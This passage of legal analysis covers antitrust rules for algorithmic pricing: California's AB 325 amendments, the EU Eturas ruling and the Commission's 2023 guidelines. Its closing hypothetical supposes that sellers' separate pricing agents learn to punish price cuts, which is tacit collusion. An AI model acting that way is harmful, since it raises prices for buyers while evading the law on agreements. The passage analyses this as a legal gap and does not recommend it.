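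AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. Federal courts have often dismissed lawsuits over shared pricing software at an early stage because the complaints didn't meet strict requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the new law, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. It is an open question whether federal courts will apply this easier standard to claims under California law (Morgan Lewis, *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect*, 2026).

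In the EU, a message from a platform can be enough to implicate its sellers in collusion. The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into its software. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or produced other evidence to the contrary. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its algorithm.

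Suppose two of the three sellers of German legal translations use the same supplier's pricing agent, and the agent relies on competitors' prices. In California the agent would probably count as a common pricing algorithm, but a court would still need evidence of an agreement or coercion. If each seller instead used its own agent and the agents learned to punish price cuts, the law on agreements would probably not apply, and buyers would depend on the platform's own rules.
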